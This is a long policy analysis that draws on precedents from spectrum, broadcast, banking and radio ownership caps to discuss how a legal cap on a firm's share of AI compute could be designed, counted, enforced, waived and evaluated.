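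AT&T has petitioned for another screen, for the mid-band frequencies that carry much 5G traffic. The FCC asked for comments in 2023 and was still considering the petition in August 2025. AT&T had told the FCC that it held less mid-band spectrum than T-Mobile or Verizon in several markets, so it had reason to want the screen. A compute cap with separate limits for chips suited to training and chips suited to answering users would invite the same kind of lobbying, since each firm would want the tightest limit on the type of chip its rivals had most of.

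### AT&T and EchoStar

EchoStar, which owns Boost Mobile, was building a fourth national mobile network when it ran into financial trouble in 2025. It agreed to sell AT&T two bands of spectrum for about $23 billion, with licences covering roughly 99% of the US population. FCC staff approved the sale on 12 May 2026, although it put AT&T over both thresholds in some places. The table uses figures from the FCC's *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026).

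| | All mobile spectrum | Spectrum below 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Total counted | 1,123 MHz | 204 MHz |
| Level that triggers closer review | 385 MHz | 68 MHz |
| AT&T's largest holding in any market | 405 MHz | 110 MHz |
| Where AT&T would hold about a third or more | 10 local markets, under 1% of the population | 354 local markets, about 65% of the population |

If the overall screen had been a binding cap, it would have made little difference, because AT&T could have complied by giving up about 20 MHz in a handful of markets. A binding limit on low-frequency spectrum would have changed the deal completely, because AT&T would be over it in the places where most Americans live. In at least one market, AT&T would hold more than half of the spectrum below 1 GHz.

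The FCC wrote that its screens "are not a hard cap" and examined the competition in each market. T-Mobile and Verizon both had substantial spectrum in all 354 low-frequency markets and significant market shares in 317 of them. The FCC had no usable share figures for five of the others. In the remaining 32, at least one of the two companies did not have a significant share, but the FCC found little risk to competition there as well.

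If the FCC mainly checks whether two other national carriers have enough spectrum, it will nearly always approve a purchase from the fourth. The Rural Wireless Association, which represents small carriers, and two public-interest groups objected to the concentration of spectrum in three companies. The FCC replied that it reviews the facts of a particular deal, and that the objectors hadn't identified a specific harm from this one. But a series of purchases can concentrate an industry even if each one passes such a test.

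There was still a good case for approval. EchoStar had about 7 million mobile customers at the end of 2024, or 1.2% of US connections, and only 1.3 million of its customers used its own network in 2025. Even the two public-interest groups conceded that it was better for AT&T to get the spectrum and catch up with its two larger rivals. AT&T was ready to use it, while EchoStar said it could not afford to expand its 5G network further. But the rural association said its members would be interested in some of the licences, so AT&T was not the only possible buyer everywhere.

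The FCC did attach conditions. AT&T must use its new 600 MHz licences to cover at least 75% of the population in each licence area within ten years. EchoStar had to put $2.4 billion in a trust for claims from companies that had helped build its network. Neither condition limits how much spectrum AT&T may hold.

### Limits that expire

The FCC has occasionally gone back to fixed limits, but only for one band at a time. In 2021 it limited each company to 40 MHz of the 100 MHz it was about to auction in the 3.45 GHz band. The limit lasted for four years after the auction, which closed on 4 January 2022. The FCC meant it to give bidders certainty about what they could win and keep, and smaller carriers a better chance. Twenty-three of the 33 qualified bidders won licences.

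AT&T obtained two waivers before the four years ended. The first was for a swap of leases with a subsidiary of a telephone cooperative in South Carolina. The cooperative had won licences that extended beyond the area it served, so it leased the outlying parts to AT&T and received a lease on AT&T's spectrum within its own area. Each then held up to 80 MHz in some places. FCC staff approved the swap in August 2025, four and a half months before the limit expired, and wrote in *Applications of AT&T Mobility Spectrum, LLC and FTC Management Group, Inc* (2025) that the limit had largely achieved its purpose.

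The second waiver came on 3 December 2025, 32 days before the limit expired, and let AT&T buy licences from the former UScellular. FCC staff wrote in *Applications of New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC and United States Cellular Corporation* (2025) that making the companies wait would put "form over substance". The seller no longer ran a mobile network, so without the waiver its spectrum could have sat unused until January, but a 32-day wait would not have harmed customers much. If a regulator will waive a limit because it is about to expire, the limit effectively ends before the date in the rule.

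Critics said the limit was meant to prevent one company from gathering too much spectrum, and that the waivers defeated this purpose. AT&T said the limit was only meant to bring more bidders into the auction. On that account, the limit had mostly achieved its purpose by 2022, so it hardly mattered when the FCC dropped it. The dispute would have been easier to settle if the rule had stated its purpose.

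The limit expired on 4 January 2026, before the FCC decided on the EchoStar sale. That sale left AT&T with all 100 MHz of the band in at least one market.

An expiry date saves a regulator from updating an old number, but it ends the limit regardless of market conditions. A safer provision would replace the old number on that date with a new one calculated by formula, unless the regulator decides otherwise. Firms then couldn't count on escaping the limit by waiting for the deadline.

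The FCC set no holding limit for its next large auction, which covers 160 MHz of new mobile spectrum. In *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026), adopted in July, it rejected requests to limit what one bidder could win, saying that such limits may keep companies out of an auction unnecessarily and that nobody had shown a specific threat to competition. It will instead review the winners' holdings afterwards. That lets it judge actual results, but taking spectrum from a company that has just won it will probably be harder than announcing a limit beforehand.

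The FCC will add the 160 MHz to the total when the auction closes. The screen is a third of the total, so it will rise by about 53 MHz, which is more than the entire original cap of 45 MHz. It will rise even for carriers that win nothing, and before anyone can use all the new spectrum, because satellite companies must first move out. The equivalent for compute would be to count chips that a firm has ordered but cannot yet switch on toward the total. The limit would then rise for every firm before the computing power exists.

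### Percentage caps in Britain and India

Other countries have used percentages without giving up the prohibition. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, capped each mobile company's overall share of spectrum at 37% in its 2018 and 2021 auctions. It converted the percentage into a fixed amount for each auction, 340 MHz in 2018 and 416 MHz in 2021. Bidders could therefore plan around a definite number, and Ofcom didn't have to reargue the right share every time the total grew.

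In the 2021 auction, the cap let BT, the largest holder, buy no more than 120 MHz, while Vodafone could buy 190 MHz. The cap was loose, since three operators could have held all the spectrum without exceeding it, and Britain then had four operators. It also applied only to the auction, so when Vodafone and Three merged in 2025, the competition authority had to examine the deal separately. The merged company sold some of its spectrum to a rival.

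India had a tighter limit of 25% of the spectrum assigned in each region, along with a limit of 50% in each band. In 2018 it raised the overall limit to 35% and replaced the limit for each band with a single limit of 50% on a company's combined holdings below 1 GHz. For its 2022 auction it changed the system again and set limits of 40% for separate groups of bands, which made the limit below 1 GHz stricter even as the overall rules became looser.

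The increase from 25% to 35% came after the number of companies had fallen. Reliance Jio entered the market in 2016 and cut prices, several operators then closed or merged, and a 25% cap is awkward when only three large private companies are left. Growth in the total can't explain the increase, because a percentage already allows for growth. Expressing a cap as a percentage therefore removes one reason to raise it, but firms and governments will still find others.

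### How fast a compute cap would go out of date

AI compute is growing much faster than spectrum ever did. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute today, the total grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, and the law limits each firm to 25 units.

| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World total | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Cap of 25 units, as a share of the total | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1.6% |
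| Fewest firms that could hold it all | 4 | 10 | 25 | 63 |

A limit fixed at 45 MHz would have fallen from 25% of mobile spectrum to 4% over about 25 years. At the rate AI compute is growing, a fixed compute cap would shrink by the same proportion in two years.

The last row shows that an absolute cap can limit the whole industry. If only eight firms could run large data centres, they could hold at most 200 units between them, so the total could only double. A legislature might want that, particularly if it thought AI was advancing too fast. But it should choose such a limit openly, rather than arrive at one by forgetting to update a rule about market shares.

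The real growth rate may be higher than in the example. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's installed AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 each year since 2022. At that rate, a cap fixed at 25% of today's capacity would equal 7.6% of the total after one year and 2.3% after two.

The relevant figure is growth in installed capacity, which is easy to confuse with growth in chip sales. If chipmakers sold 10 million identical chips every year, sales would not grow, but the installed total would rise from 10 million to 20 million to 30 million, ignoring chips that wear out. When sales growth slows after a boom, installed capacity can keep growing faster than sales for some time, so a drafter who used sales growth could set the limit too low.

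One remedy is to write the expected growth into the law, so that a limit of 25 units becomes 62.5 after a year and about 156 after two. This is easy to administer but works only if the forecast is accurate.

| Actual growth | Share allowed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times a year | 19% | 14% | 11% |
| 2.5 times a year | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1.5 times a year | 42% | 69% | No limit |

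The risk is greater if total compute grows more slowly than the schedule assumes, because the limit then becomes too loose. If a limit is too tight, the firms it restricts will soon complain, but a loose one may go unnoticed until a single firm owns most of the world's compute. Any automatic increase therefore needs a second condition, such as a maximum share of total compute that no firm may exceed, however high the scheduled limit rises.

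### Counting everyone's chips

A share cap avoids the forecasting problem, but somebody has to count the total. That was easy for spectrum, because the FCC issues the licences and knows how many megahertz each one covers. Banks report their deposits every quarter. Nobody has a comparable register of the world's AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate the total from company accounts, announcements and analysts' figures.

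Errors in the estimated total matter most for firms near the limit. Suppose a firm has 22 units and the best estimate of the total is 100, but the true figure could be anywhere from 80 to 120. The firm's share is then between 18% and 27.5%, so the regulator couldn't say with confidence whether it was above a 25% cap. The firm would have strong reason to challenge the count in court.

The regulator would also have to measure the firm and the total on the same date. The limit on financial companies' liabilities uses the total from the end of the previous year, which does little harm in an industry that grows by a few per cent annually, but the same method would badly overstate a firm's share of compute. If a firm kept a steady 20% share while the total grew 2.5 times in a year, its share would look like 50% by the end of the year when measured against the old total. Even a three-month delay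 would make it look like 25%.

A national total would be easier to count than a world total, because a government can require reports from every large data centre on its own territory. But it would miss whatever a firm builds abroad, unless the law counted foreign data centres in both the firm's holding and the total. For a world total, the best starting point is probably the chip designers, since there are few of them and they know what they have sold. The regulator would have to subtract chips that owners have scrapped and estimate chip output in countries that don't cooperate. China is the obvious difficulty, because an error in the estimate for China would change the permitted holding of every American firm.

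The most practical arrangement is probably the one Ofcom used, in which the law fixes a percentage and the regulator calculates a quantity from it. For compute, the regulator would need to publish a new quantity every quarter. A firm could then check its holding against that number without knowing what its rivals had, and anyone could dispute the total when the regulator published it, before a particular firm's purchase depended on it.

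Firms order chips many months before they arrive, however, so they would also need some idea of future limits. The regulator could promise never to reduce the quantity, which would make it safe to order up to the current limit. A firm that ordered more, expecting the total to grow, would have to leave the extra chips switched off or resell them if the total grew too little.

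## Deciding who may change or waive the cap

Compute grows so fast that a cap on it will need frequent adjustment, and whoever can adjust the cap may also be able to abolish it. Congress set the television ownership cap at 39% in 2004. Twenty-two years later, the FCC and its opponents are in court over whether the agency can change that figure or only Congress can.

### Fox v. FCC and the 2004 act

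In 1996 Congress told the FCC to "modify its rules" by raising the television cap to 35%. The same law required the commission to review its ownership rules every two years and to repeal or change any that no longer served the public interest. The FCC finished its first review in 2000 and kept the 35% cap, partly because it wanted to see how recent changes worked out. Fox and other networks sued over that decision.

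In *Fox Television Stations v. FCC* (2002), the D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had not justified keeping the cap. The FCC wanted to wait and see what happened, which was a weak reason given that Congress had ordered a review every two years. The court sent the decision back to the commission and left the cap in force meanwhile. It gave no special weight to Congress's choice of 35%, holding that the choice "determined only the starting point" for later reviews. In a second opinion that year, the court remarked that if Congress had wanted to protect the cap from those reviews, "it need only have enshrined the 35% cap in the statute itself".

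The FCC raised the limit to 45% in June 2003. Congress overruled it the following January, in one section of a large spending act. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, her dissent from this year's repeal, lists four things that Congress did in that section:

- It replaced 35% with 39% in the 1996 instruction to the FCC.
- It took the 39% limit out of the periodic review, which it also moved from every two years to every four.
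- It barred the FCC from using a power called forbearance to excuse anyone from the limit.
- It gave any company that went over 39% by acquiring a station two years to get back under, with an exemption for companies that population growth had carried over.

The act gives the FCC an instruction about the agency's own rules and includes three provisions that treat 39% as a limit already in place, but no sentence in it forbids a company to exceed 39%. Both sides base their arguments on this odd wording.

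### Can the FCC change the 39%?

In the final version of its repeal, the FCC argues that the power to "modify its rules", the wording Congress used in 1996, includes the power to change them again later. It reads the 1996 number as only a starting point, and notes that Congress kept the same wording in 2004 when it changed the number. It also relies on its general power to regulate in the public interest, which it has had since 1934 and says Congress never withdrew.

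On this reading, Congress ended the FCC's duty to reconsider the cap periodically but left the agency free to do so when it chose. Congress would have had good reason to want this, because the networks had used the periodic review to win in 2002. Without that review, they could no longer attack the cap simply because the FCC had failed to defend it on schedule.

Gomez replies that 35% was a starting point only because Congress had ordered regular reviews, and that the court's reasoning no longer applied once Congress exempted the 39% limit from them. She adds that Congress legislated on national television ownership in 1984, 1996 and 2004, and that in 1984 and 2004 it did so to stop the FCC from loosening a limit. In 1985 the FCC dropped its plan to phase out the station limit. The FCC's draft order attributes that decision to the agency's own caution, but Gomez attributes it to Congress,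 which had blocked the phase-out in another spending act.

The court's remark about enshrining the figure helps the FCC less than it might seem to. The judges were explaining how Congress could have kept the cap out of the periodic review. Gomez says the FCC reads the remark as explaining how Congress could have removed the agency's power to alter the cap at all. Congress did keep the cap out of the review in 2004, but by exempting it directly.

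Gomez's argument from forbearance, the FCC's power to stop applying parts of communications law that are no longer needed, is weaker. She argues that an agency needs this power only for statutes, so Congress must have thought of the 39% cap as statutory when it ruled forbearance out. But the forbearance provision covers "any regulation" as well as the statute, and it applies to telecommunications carriers, which television stations are not. The ban is therefore little evidence of whether the cap is set by statute or by FCC rule, though it does suggest that Congress wanted to block every way around the cap that it could think of.

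The two-year deadline creates difficulties for both sides. A company can go over 39% by acquiring a station only if the FCC approves the transfer, so Congress seems to have expected the FCC to approve one sometimes. That is a problem for the view that the commission can never let a company exceed the limit, even briefly. But the deadline is in the statute, so the FCC can't repeal it. Read literally, it would still require a company above 39% to sell stations within two years, even if the FCC had changed or repealed its own rule. The FCC could answer that without the rule there is no limit to exceed, but that would mean Congress wrote a deadline the agency could nullify whenever it chose.

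Gomez also cites three Republicans. Mike O'Rielly, a former FCC commissioner who took part in the 2004 negotiations, has written that the agency cannot modify the cap. Tom DeLay, then the House majority leader, calls it "a statute, not a suggestion". Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the FCC, doubts that it can change without an act of Congress. These statements are good evidence of what some of the negotiators intended, but courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law years after passing it.

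The FCC said in a news release that chairs from both parties had consistently claimed the power to change the cap (FCC, 2026). That history supports the FCC's position, but it has carried less weight since June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The American Television Alliance (2025), a coalition of pay-television companies, cites the decision in a white paper arguing that the FCC lacks the authority to change the cap. The Joint Broadcasters (2025) replied that opponents of repeal had misread both the statute and recent case law.

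The question is close because Congress did not say in 2004 whether the FCC could later change the cap. The opponents better explain what Congress was trying to do, since overruling the 45% limit would have achieved little if the FCC could bring it back a year later. But the FCC's reading fits the main instruction better, because that instruction is about an agency's rules.

### Who gains from each reading

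Cable and satellite companies pay television stations for permission to carry them. An owner with stations in more cities can threaten to withdraw its channels from more of a company's customers at once, and can usually charge more, so cable and satellite companies save money if the cap survives. Gomez expects repeal to raise the fees they pay and drive away their customers. In its draft, the FCC discussed higher fees as a possible harm to weigh in individual deals.

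Large station owners have the opposite interest. They want to spread their costs over more stations and bargain harder with distributors and networks. Unions of journalists and writers expect merged companies to cut jobs. The NewsGuild (2026), the largest American union of journalists, is challenging the repeal in a coalition with two branches of the Writers Guild, a broadcast technicians' union and several nonprofits. The FCC also has a stake, because the case will decide how much power it has.

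A Nexstar spokesperson complained that the antitrust suit against the company's merger wasted public money "to protect private equity-owned DIRECTV" (Patton, 2026, *Nexstar Urges Appeals Court to Narrow Nationwide TEGNA Merger Injunction*). DirecTV surely is protecting itself, but that has no bearing on whether the merger breaks the law, and opponents with money at stake can help enforce a cap. The public-interest groups that challenged the UHF discount could not show an injury. A company facing a larger bill can do so more easily. In March 2026 the two kinds of opponent joined forces in the D.C. Circuit (Cole, 2026, *FCC Can't Waive TV Broadcast Cap For Nexstar, DC Circ. Told*).

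### The Nexstar waiver

In December 2017 the FCC asked for comments on changing or ending the cap, but it then took no action. In June 2025 its Media Bureau, the staff office that handles broadcasting, invited new comments to update the record. Two months later Nexstar agreed to buy Tegna for $6.2 billion. The cap plainly prohibited the purchase, but Nexstar was betting that it would be loosened.

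On 19 March 2026 the Media Bureau approved the deal without a new rule by waiving the cap for a company with a reach of 54.5%, even after the UHF discount. According to an FCC (2026) court filing, the bureau also waived the limit on owning several stations in the same local market, in 21 markets. It found that special circumstances justified both waivers and that both would serve the public interest.

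The FCC's staff cited, among other benefits, a better balance of power between local stations and the four big networks. That may be a good reason to let station owners grow, but it applies to almost any large station owner that wants to buy another. A waiver is supposed to rest on what is unusual about one case. If the reason would cover every similar case, the agency is in effect deciding that the rule is wrong, and it should have to change the rule openly.

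The next day, opponents asked the full commission to overturn the staff's decision. They also went to court on 21 and 23 March, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed their challenges on 9 July in *Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania, et al. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026). Under communications law, nobody can take a staff decision to court until the commissioners have ruled on it, and the law sets no deadline for them to rule. The FCC told the court that it expected to act by the end of the year. The judges declined to make the FCC act sooner, because a delay of about three months was not serious enough to justify such an unusual order.

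Staff waived a limit that Congress had set, and the companies completed their merger. People who thought the waiver illegal could not challenge it in court unless the commissioners voted on it, which they never had to do.

A separate antitrust case did slow the merger. Thirteen state attorneys general and DirecTV are suing under competition law, which the waiver did not affect. On 17 April a federal judge in California ordered Nexstar to hold Tegna's assets separately, run its stations independently and preserve their existing relationships with cable and satellite companies. The D.C. Circuit then cited this injunction as one reason the waiver's opponents did not need emergency relief. Bastidas (2026) reported in *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments* that on 6 August the California judge found Nexstar had violated the order through appointments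 to a board.

Jacobson's *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal* (2026) reported that a three-judge panel heard arguments about the injunction on 17 November. The trial should begin in early July 2027, according to Law360's *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*. By then the companies will have been under common ownership for more than a year.

### The repeal and the challenges to it

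On 6 August, the same day as the California ruling, the commissioners voted 2–1 to repeal the cap. Brendan Carr, the chairman, and Olivia Trusty voted in favour, and Gomez against. The FCC said one advantage of case-by-case review was that it would no longer have to find special circumstances before approving a deal above 39%.

The FCC released the final text on 1 October, eight weeks after the vote. The next day, ten state and regional cable associations asked the commission to suspend the repeal during court review. Their request, the Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania's *Petition for Stay and Injunction Pending Judicial Review* (2026), argues that the repeal violates the 2004 act and, separately, that the FCC's reasoning was arbitrary. The coalition of unions and nonprofits filed its own request that month. Broadcasters urged the commission to refuse the cable groups'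 request, according to Law360's *Delay In 39% Audience Cap Lift Not Needed, Broadcasters Say*.

The claim about the 2004 act is probably the stronger of the two. In 2017 the FCC repealed another old ownership rule, which had stopped one company from owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same place. An appeals court threw out the repeal in 2019, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2021. That ruling will make it hard to persuade judges that the FCC weighed the evidence badly. But nobody in the newspaper case disputed the FCC's authority to repeal the rule.

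The repeal appeared in the Federal Register on 12 November, which opened the period for legal challenges. In late November the coalition asked the Ninth Circuit to review the repeal and to suspend it in the meantime. Butts reported that the coalition wants to prevent harm that a later victory could not undo, since separating merged companies is difficult. Jacobson reported that the American Television Alliance and NCTA, the cable industry's main trade group, filed their challenges in the D.C. Circuit. Federal law normally combines challenges to the same order, so one court will probably decide them all.

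The lawsuits over the television cap were still pending on 2 December 2026. That day, *TV Cap Lawsuits Offer Radio a Legal Preview* (Jacobson, 2026) reported that the FCC was preparing to vote on its radio ownership limits on 17 December. The repeal of the television cap takes effect on 11 January 2027 unless a court suspends it first.

If the courts decide that only Congress can change the 39% cap, both the repeal and the Nexstar waiver will be at legal risk. If they side with the FCC, broadcasters will gain only limited security, because a commission that can abolish the cap under its general authority could also restore it, at 39% or at 25%, once its majority changes, just as a new majority restored the UHF discount.

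### Two deposit caps in one statute

The 10% national deposit cap and the 30% state cap are in the same section of the U.S. Code. Congress enacted both in 1994 but gave different people the power to change them.

Congress kept the power to change the national limit and gave the Federal Reserve Board no power to waive the limit except for failing banks. When Bank of America wanted the limit changed in 2007, it needed a majority in both houses of Congress. It found almost no allies, and the limit is still 10%.

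States can replace the 30% limit with a higher or lower one, as long as they don't discriminate against out-of-state banks. A state's banking supervisor can also approve a particular purchase above 30%, on the same condition. More than 15 states have now abolished their limits, up from four without one in 2005.

The state and national limits differ in more than who has the power to change them. A bank can reach 30% of deposits in a small state long before it reaches 10% of deposits nationally, so more banks had a reason to lobby against the state limits. A state may also worry that a large bank will move its headquarters to a friendlier state, while Congress has less reason to worry about a bank leaving. Still, a bank that wanted a higher state limit had to persuade only one legislature, and in some cases only one official.

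The statute that made the national cap durable also contained the savings-bank gap, so the Board could not close the gap, and Congress did not do so until 2010.

### Legal forms for a compute cap

A government could limit one firm's compute through a statute, an agency rule, an executive order, voluntary pledges from firms or a treaty. The table compares how each could be undone under American law.

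| Form | Who can undo it | How quickly | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure in a statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house | Usually years, but months if it goes into a spending bill | Almost nobody if Congress repeals it; injured firms or people if an agency ignores it |
| Agency rule | The agency's leaders, or its staff by waiver | A year or two to repeal; months to waive | Anyone the decision injures, once it is final |
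| Executive order | The president or a successor | A day | Almost nobody |
| Voluntary pledge | The firm that made it | A day | A regulator or investors if the firm secretly breaks it; usually nobody if it withdraws openly |
| Treaty | Any member government, by withdrawing | Often six months to two years | Other governments, if the treaty provides for it |

A cap set by statute is the hardest to undo, but Congress can sometimes act quickly. It replaced the FCC's 45% television limit with 39% in only seven months because it could put the change in a spending bill. The bigger danger is that the executive branch won't enforce the statute. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app by January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but President Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it while he arranged a sale. Congress had left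 enforcement to the attorney general, so TikTok's rivals had no easy way to get the law enforced. A compute statute could avoid this problem by letting competitors or customers sue a firm that exceeds the cap.

How easily people can challenge an agency's decision depends on the law the agency acted under. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of AI chips that included something close to an ownership cap. A cloud company seeking one kind of general export permission could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any single country outside a group of close allies. In May, days before companies had to comply, a new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on challenging agencies, so anyone who wanted to keep the rule had little hope in court, unlike defenders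 of the television cap, who have an arguable case.

A later president can revoke a cap set by executive order. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and owners to report very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. A president would also struggle to impose a cap by order. An order can direct federal agencies, but it binds private firms only if a statute allows it. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952 because no statute authorized the seizure.

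A firm can drop its own pledge when it becomes inconvenient. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the promise from its published principles. If several firms pledged together to limit their compute, they may also be breaking antitrust law, which can bar competitors from agreeing to restrict what they buy or produce, and their customers could sue them for keeping the pledge. Congress would probably have to grant an exemption, and it could instead write the cap into law.

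A treaty is the only one of the five that could limit firms in several countries at once, but treaties usually bind governments, so each government would need its own law to limit its firms. That law could outlast the treaty. A government can easily withdraw from a treaty if it is willing to wait. The naval treaty of 1922 capped the battleship tonnage of each of five powers. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended two years later. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, and the courts have not stopped them.

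### Dividing the power

Putting the cap in a statute seems the best way to make it last. Congress could set the percentage and leave an agency to calculate the quantity of compute it represents. The statute should prohibit excess holdings directly, with wording such as "No firm may hold more than 20% of AI compute." Saying that "the agency shall modify its rules to set a limit of 20%" would repeat the mistake of 2004 and invite a lawsuit about what the agency may do next. The statute should also state whether the agency can change the percentage. Congress might reasonably let it choose any figure between, say, 15% and 25%, and require new legislation for anything outside that range.

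The agency should be able to add to the definitions of what counts toward the cap without waiting for Congress, because new kinds of chip will appear and firms will find gaps like the one for savings banks. But an agency with full control of the conversion rates could double every firm's allowance without changing the 20% cap, an effect like that of the UHF discount. The statute could let the agency tighten definitions by ordinary rule but require an act of Congress for any change that would let firms hold much more compute.

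Waivers are the hardest part to get right. Some flexibility is useful because nobody can foresee every case, but officials who can exempt one firm from a limit can do that firm a valuable favor. Members of the coalition against repealing the television cap accuse Carr of rewarding companies that are friendly to President Trump. Their press statements don't prove this, but the suspicion is hard to dispel when officials can grant waivers. A compute cap with waivers would give officials the same power over some of the richest companies in the world.

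The Nexstar case suggests three protections. The agency's leaders should have to vote on a waiver, so that nobody can keep it out of court by leaving the decision to staff. The waiver should expire, and it should not take effect until opponents have had time to ask a judge to suspend it. Thirty days might be enough. Without that delay, a firm could switch on its extra chips the day it got the waiver. A court could later make it sell the chips, but the firm would keep any models it had trained in the meantime.

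## Judging whether a cap did its job

Officials deciding whether to change, waive or abolish a cap need to know what it has achieved. They need an estimate of what would have happened without it, because industries change for many reasons at once and a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the cap's effect. They also have to decide which result to judge the cap by, since it can limit the largest firm's size while the market as a whole becomes more concentrated.

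The table compares a market that has no cap with two markets that comply with a cap of 25%.

| Market | Largest firm | Top four firms | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap: one firm with 40%, twelve with 5% each | 40% | 55% | 1,900 |
| Cap of 25%: one firm with 25%, fifteen with 5% each | 25% | 40% | 1,000 |
| Cap of 25%: four firms with 25% each | 25% | 100% | 2,500 |

If a cap turned the first market into the second, its supporters would have everything they wanted. If the smaller firms merged up to the limit and produced the third, the cap would still have shrunk the biggest firm, but four firms would own the whole market.

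### Banking

ILSR put the top five banks' share of US deposits at 12% when the deposit cap became law in 1994 and at nearly 40% fifteen years later. It gave no source for either figure, but both are plausible. In June 1994 the largest bank held 3.7% and the second largest 2.7%, so the top five held at most 14.5%. By 2014 three banks each held more than 10%, which is consistent with about 40% for the top five.

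The cap could have worked as written despite that increase, because five banks could together reach 50% without any of them exceeding 10% through acquisitions. ILSR concluded that the limit was too high. In 2012, Senator Sherrod Brown proposed a stricter limit that would have applied regardless of how a bank had grown and would have forced the four largest to shrink.

*A Quantitative Model of Bank Mergers* (Corbae, D'Erasmo and Smith, 2025) uses banks' regulatory filings to compare the decade before the 1994 act with the 2010s.

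| Average | 1984–1993 | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten banks' share of deposits | 24.8% | 57.8% |
| HHI for deposits, whole country | 94 | 542 |
| HHI for deposits, within a county | 2,192 | 2,576 |

The national index rose almost sixfold, while the county index rose only 18%. A regulator who looked only at local markets would have missed most of the change. The national index of 542 is still far below the 1,000 that ten banks with 10% shares would produce.

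The 1994 act removed the barriers to interstate banking and imposed the cap at the same time. Comparing the periods before and after the act therefore measures the combined effect of both changes. It can't isolate the cap's effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the act had removed the barriers without imposing a cap.

Corbae and colleagues simulated a different scenario, in which the old barriers stayed. Their model treats the ten largest banks as a single dominant bank that buys small ones. With the barriers in place, that bank holds 29% of deposits in the 2010s, compared with 55% without them. Borrowers pay slightly less, 5.1% interest rather than 5.5%, but 2% of small banks fail each year instead of 0.4%.

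The gap in deposit shares is partly built into the model, which represents the old barriers as a ban on mergers that would take the dominant bank past 25%. The researchers also chose the cost of merging so that the other result would match what happened in the 2010s. A model with one dominant bank can't test a limit on each of ten banks. It does suggest that keeping banks small leads to more bank failures, which anyone judging a cap should count.

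The cap's own effect is easier to see in the purchases it ruled out. If Bank of America, with about 9% of deposits in early 2007, had bought Wachovia, with about 4.8%, the national HHI would have risen by about 86 points (2 × 9 × 4.8). The top five's share would have risen only by the share of whichever bank moved up into fifth place. The top-five share, which critics like to quote, therefore barely changes with the mergers that a limit on each firm is best at preventing.

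The 10% deposit cap probably kept the very largest banks from buying one another in ordinary times. It did not keep deposits dispersed, and no one could have expected a cap that high to do so.

### Radio

Until 1996, one company could own no more than 20 AM and 20 FM radio stations nationwide. Congress removed that limit, and within about two years companies were proposing mergers that would put as many as 463 stations under one owner. Clear Channel grew from about 40 stations before the change to around 1,200 by the early 2000s, nearly a tenth of all stations in the country.

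A before-and-after comparison is fairly convincing evidence that the national cap had kept individual owners smaller. Their growth was enormous, it began as soon as the cap ended, and the cap would plainly have forbidden it. It is harder to judge whether the cap left listeners better off.

The best-known study of listeners is about a different limit, the number of stations a company could own in one local market. In the same act, Congress raised that limit from three or four stations to five in the smallest markets and eight in the largest, so big cities had room for more mergers than small towns. Berry and Waldfogel (2001), in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety*, used that difference as a natural experiment. They compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997, and measured variety by the number of programme formats, such as country, jazz or top 40.

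| Stations received in the market, 1993 | Markets | Owners, 1993 to 1997 | Stations, 1993 to 1997 | Formats, 1993 to 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 55 | 10.3 to 10.0 | 11.3 to 15.3 | 7.6 to 10.4 |
| 15 to 29 | 149 | 18.8 to 15.2 | 21.2 to 24.7 | 11.6 to 15.0 |
| 30 or more | 39 | 29.7 to 20.7 | 35.9 to 37.0 | 16.2 to 20.4 |

The largest markets lost the most owners and gained the fewest stations, but they added the most formats. In the main estimate, a market that lost ten owners because of the new rules had about three fewer stations and one or two more formats than it would otherwise have had.

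Berry and Waldfogel argue that a company with several stations in a city gives them different formats so that they don't compete for the same listeners. But it may keep those formats fairly close, because a gap between them would leave room for a new competitor. Two stations with the same owner in the same market had similar but not identical formats 28% of the time, compared with 22% for stations with the same owner in different markets and 18% for random pairs. Some of the extra variety may therefore have helped to keep competitors out.

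Berry and Waldfogel's finding about fewer stations held up in every check they ran. Their finding about more formats disappeared when they allowed for trends that had begun before 1993, although none of their estimates based on the rule change showed a significant loss of variety. Sweeting's *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning* (2010) found that after a merger, music stations with the same owner became less like each other but more like their competitors, so overall variety didn't increase.

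Formats are also a crude measure. Rock and alternative counted as two formats, although 14 songs were in the top 30 for both. A count of formats can't show whether a city has fewer reporters or a narrower range of opinion. The data also stop in 1997, before most of Clear Channel's growth.

In the final text of its repeal of the television cap, the FCC called its experience of reviewing radio deals one at a time "positive", but gave no figures. Radio is also a poor example of a market without caps, because local ownership limits still apply.

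Newsmax, a conservative news channel that opposed repealing the television cap, called radio a cautionary tale because owners had borrowed heavily to expand. In its draft, the FCC dismissed warnings that television groups might do the same, calling them vague and speculative. Clear Channel's successor, iHeartMedia, did go bankrupt in 2018 with about $20 billion of debt, but much of that debt came from a 2008 buyout, so the end of the radio cap is at most part of the explanation.

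### Wireless

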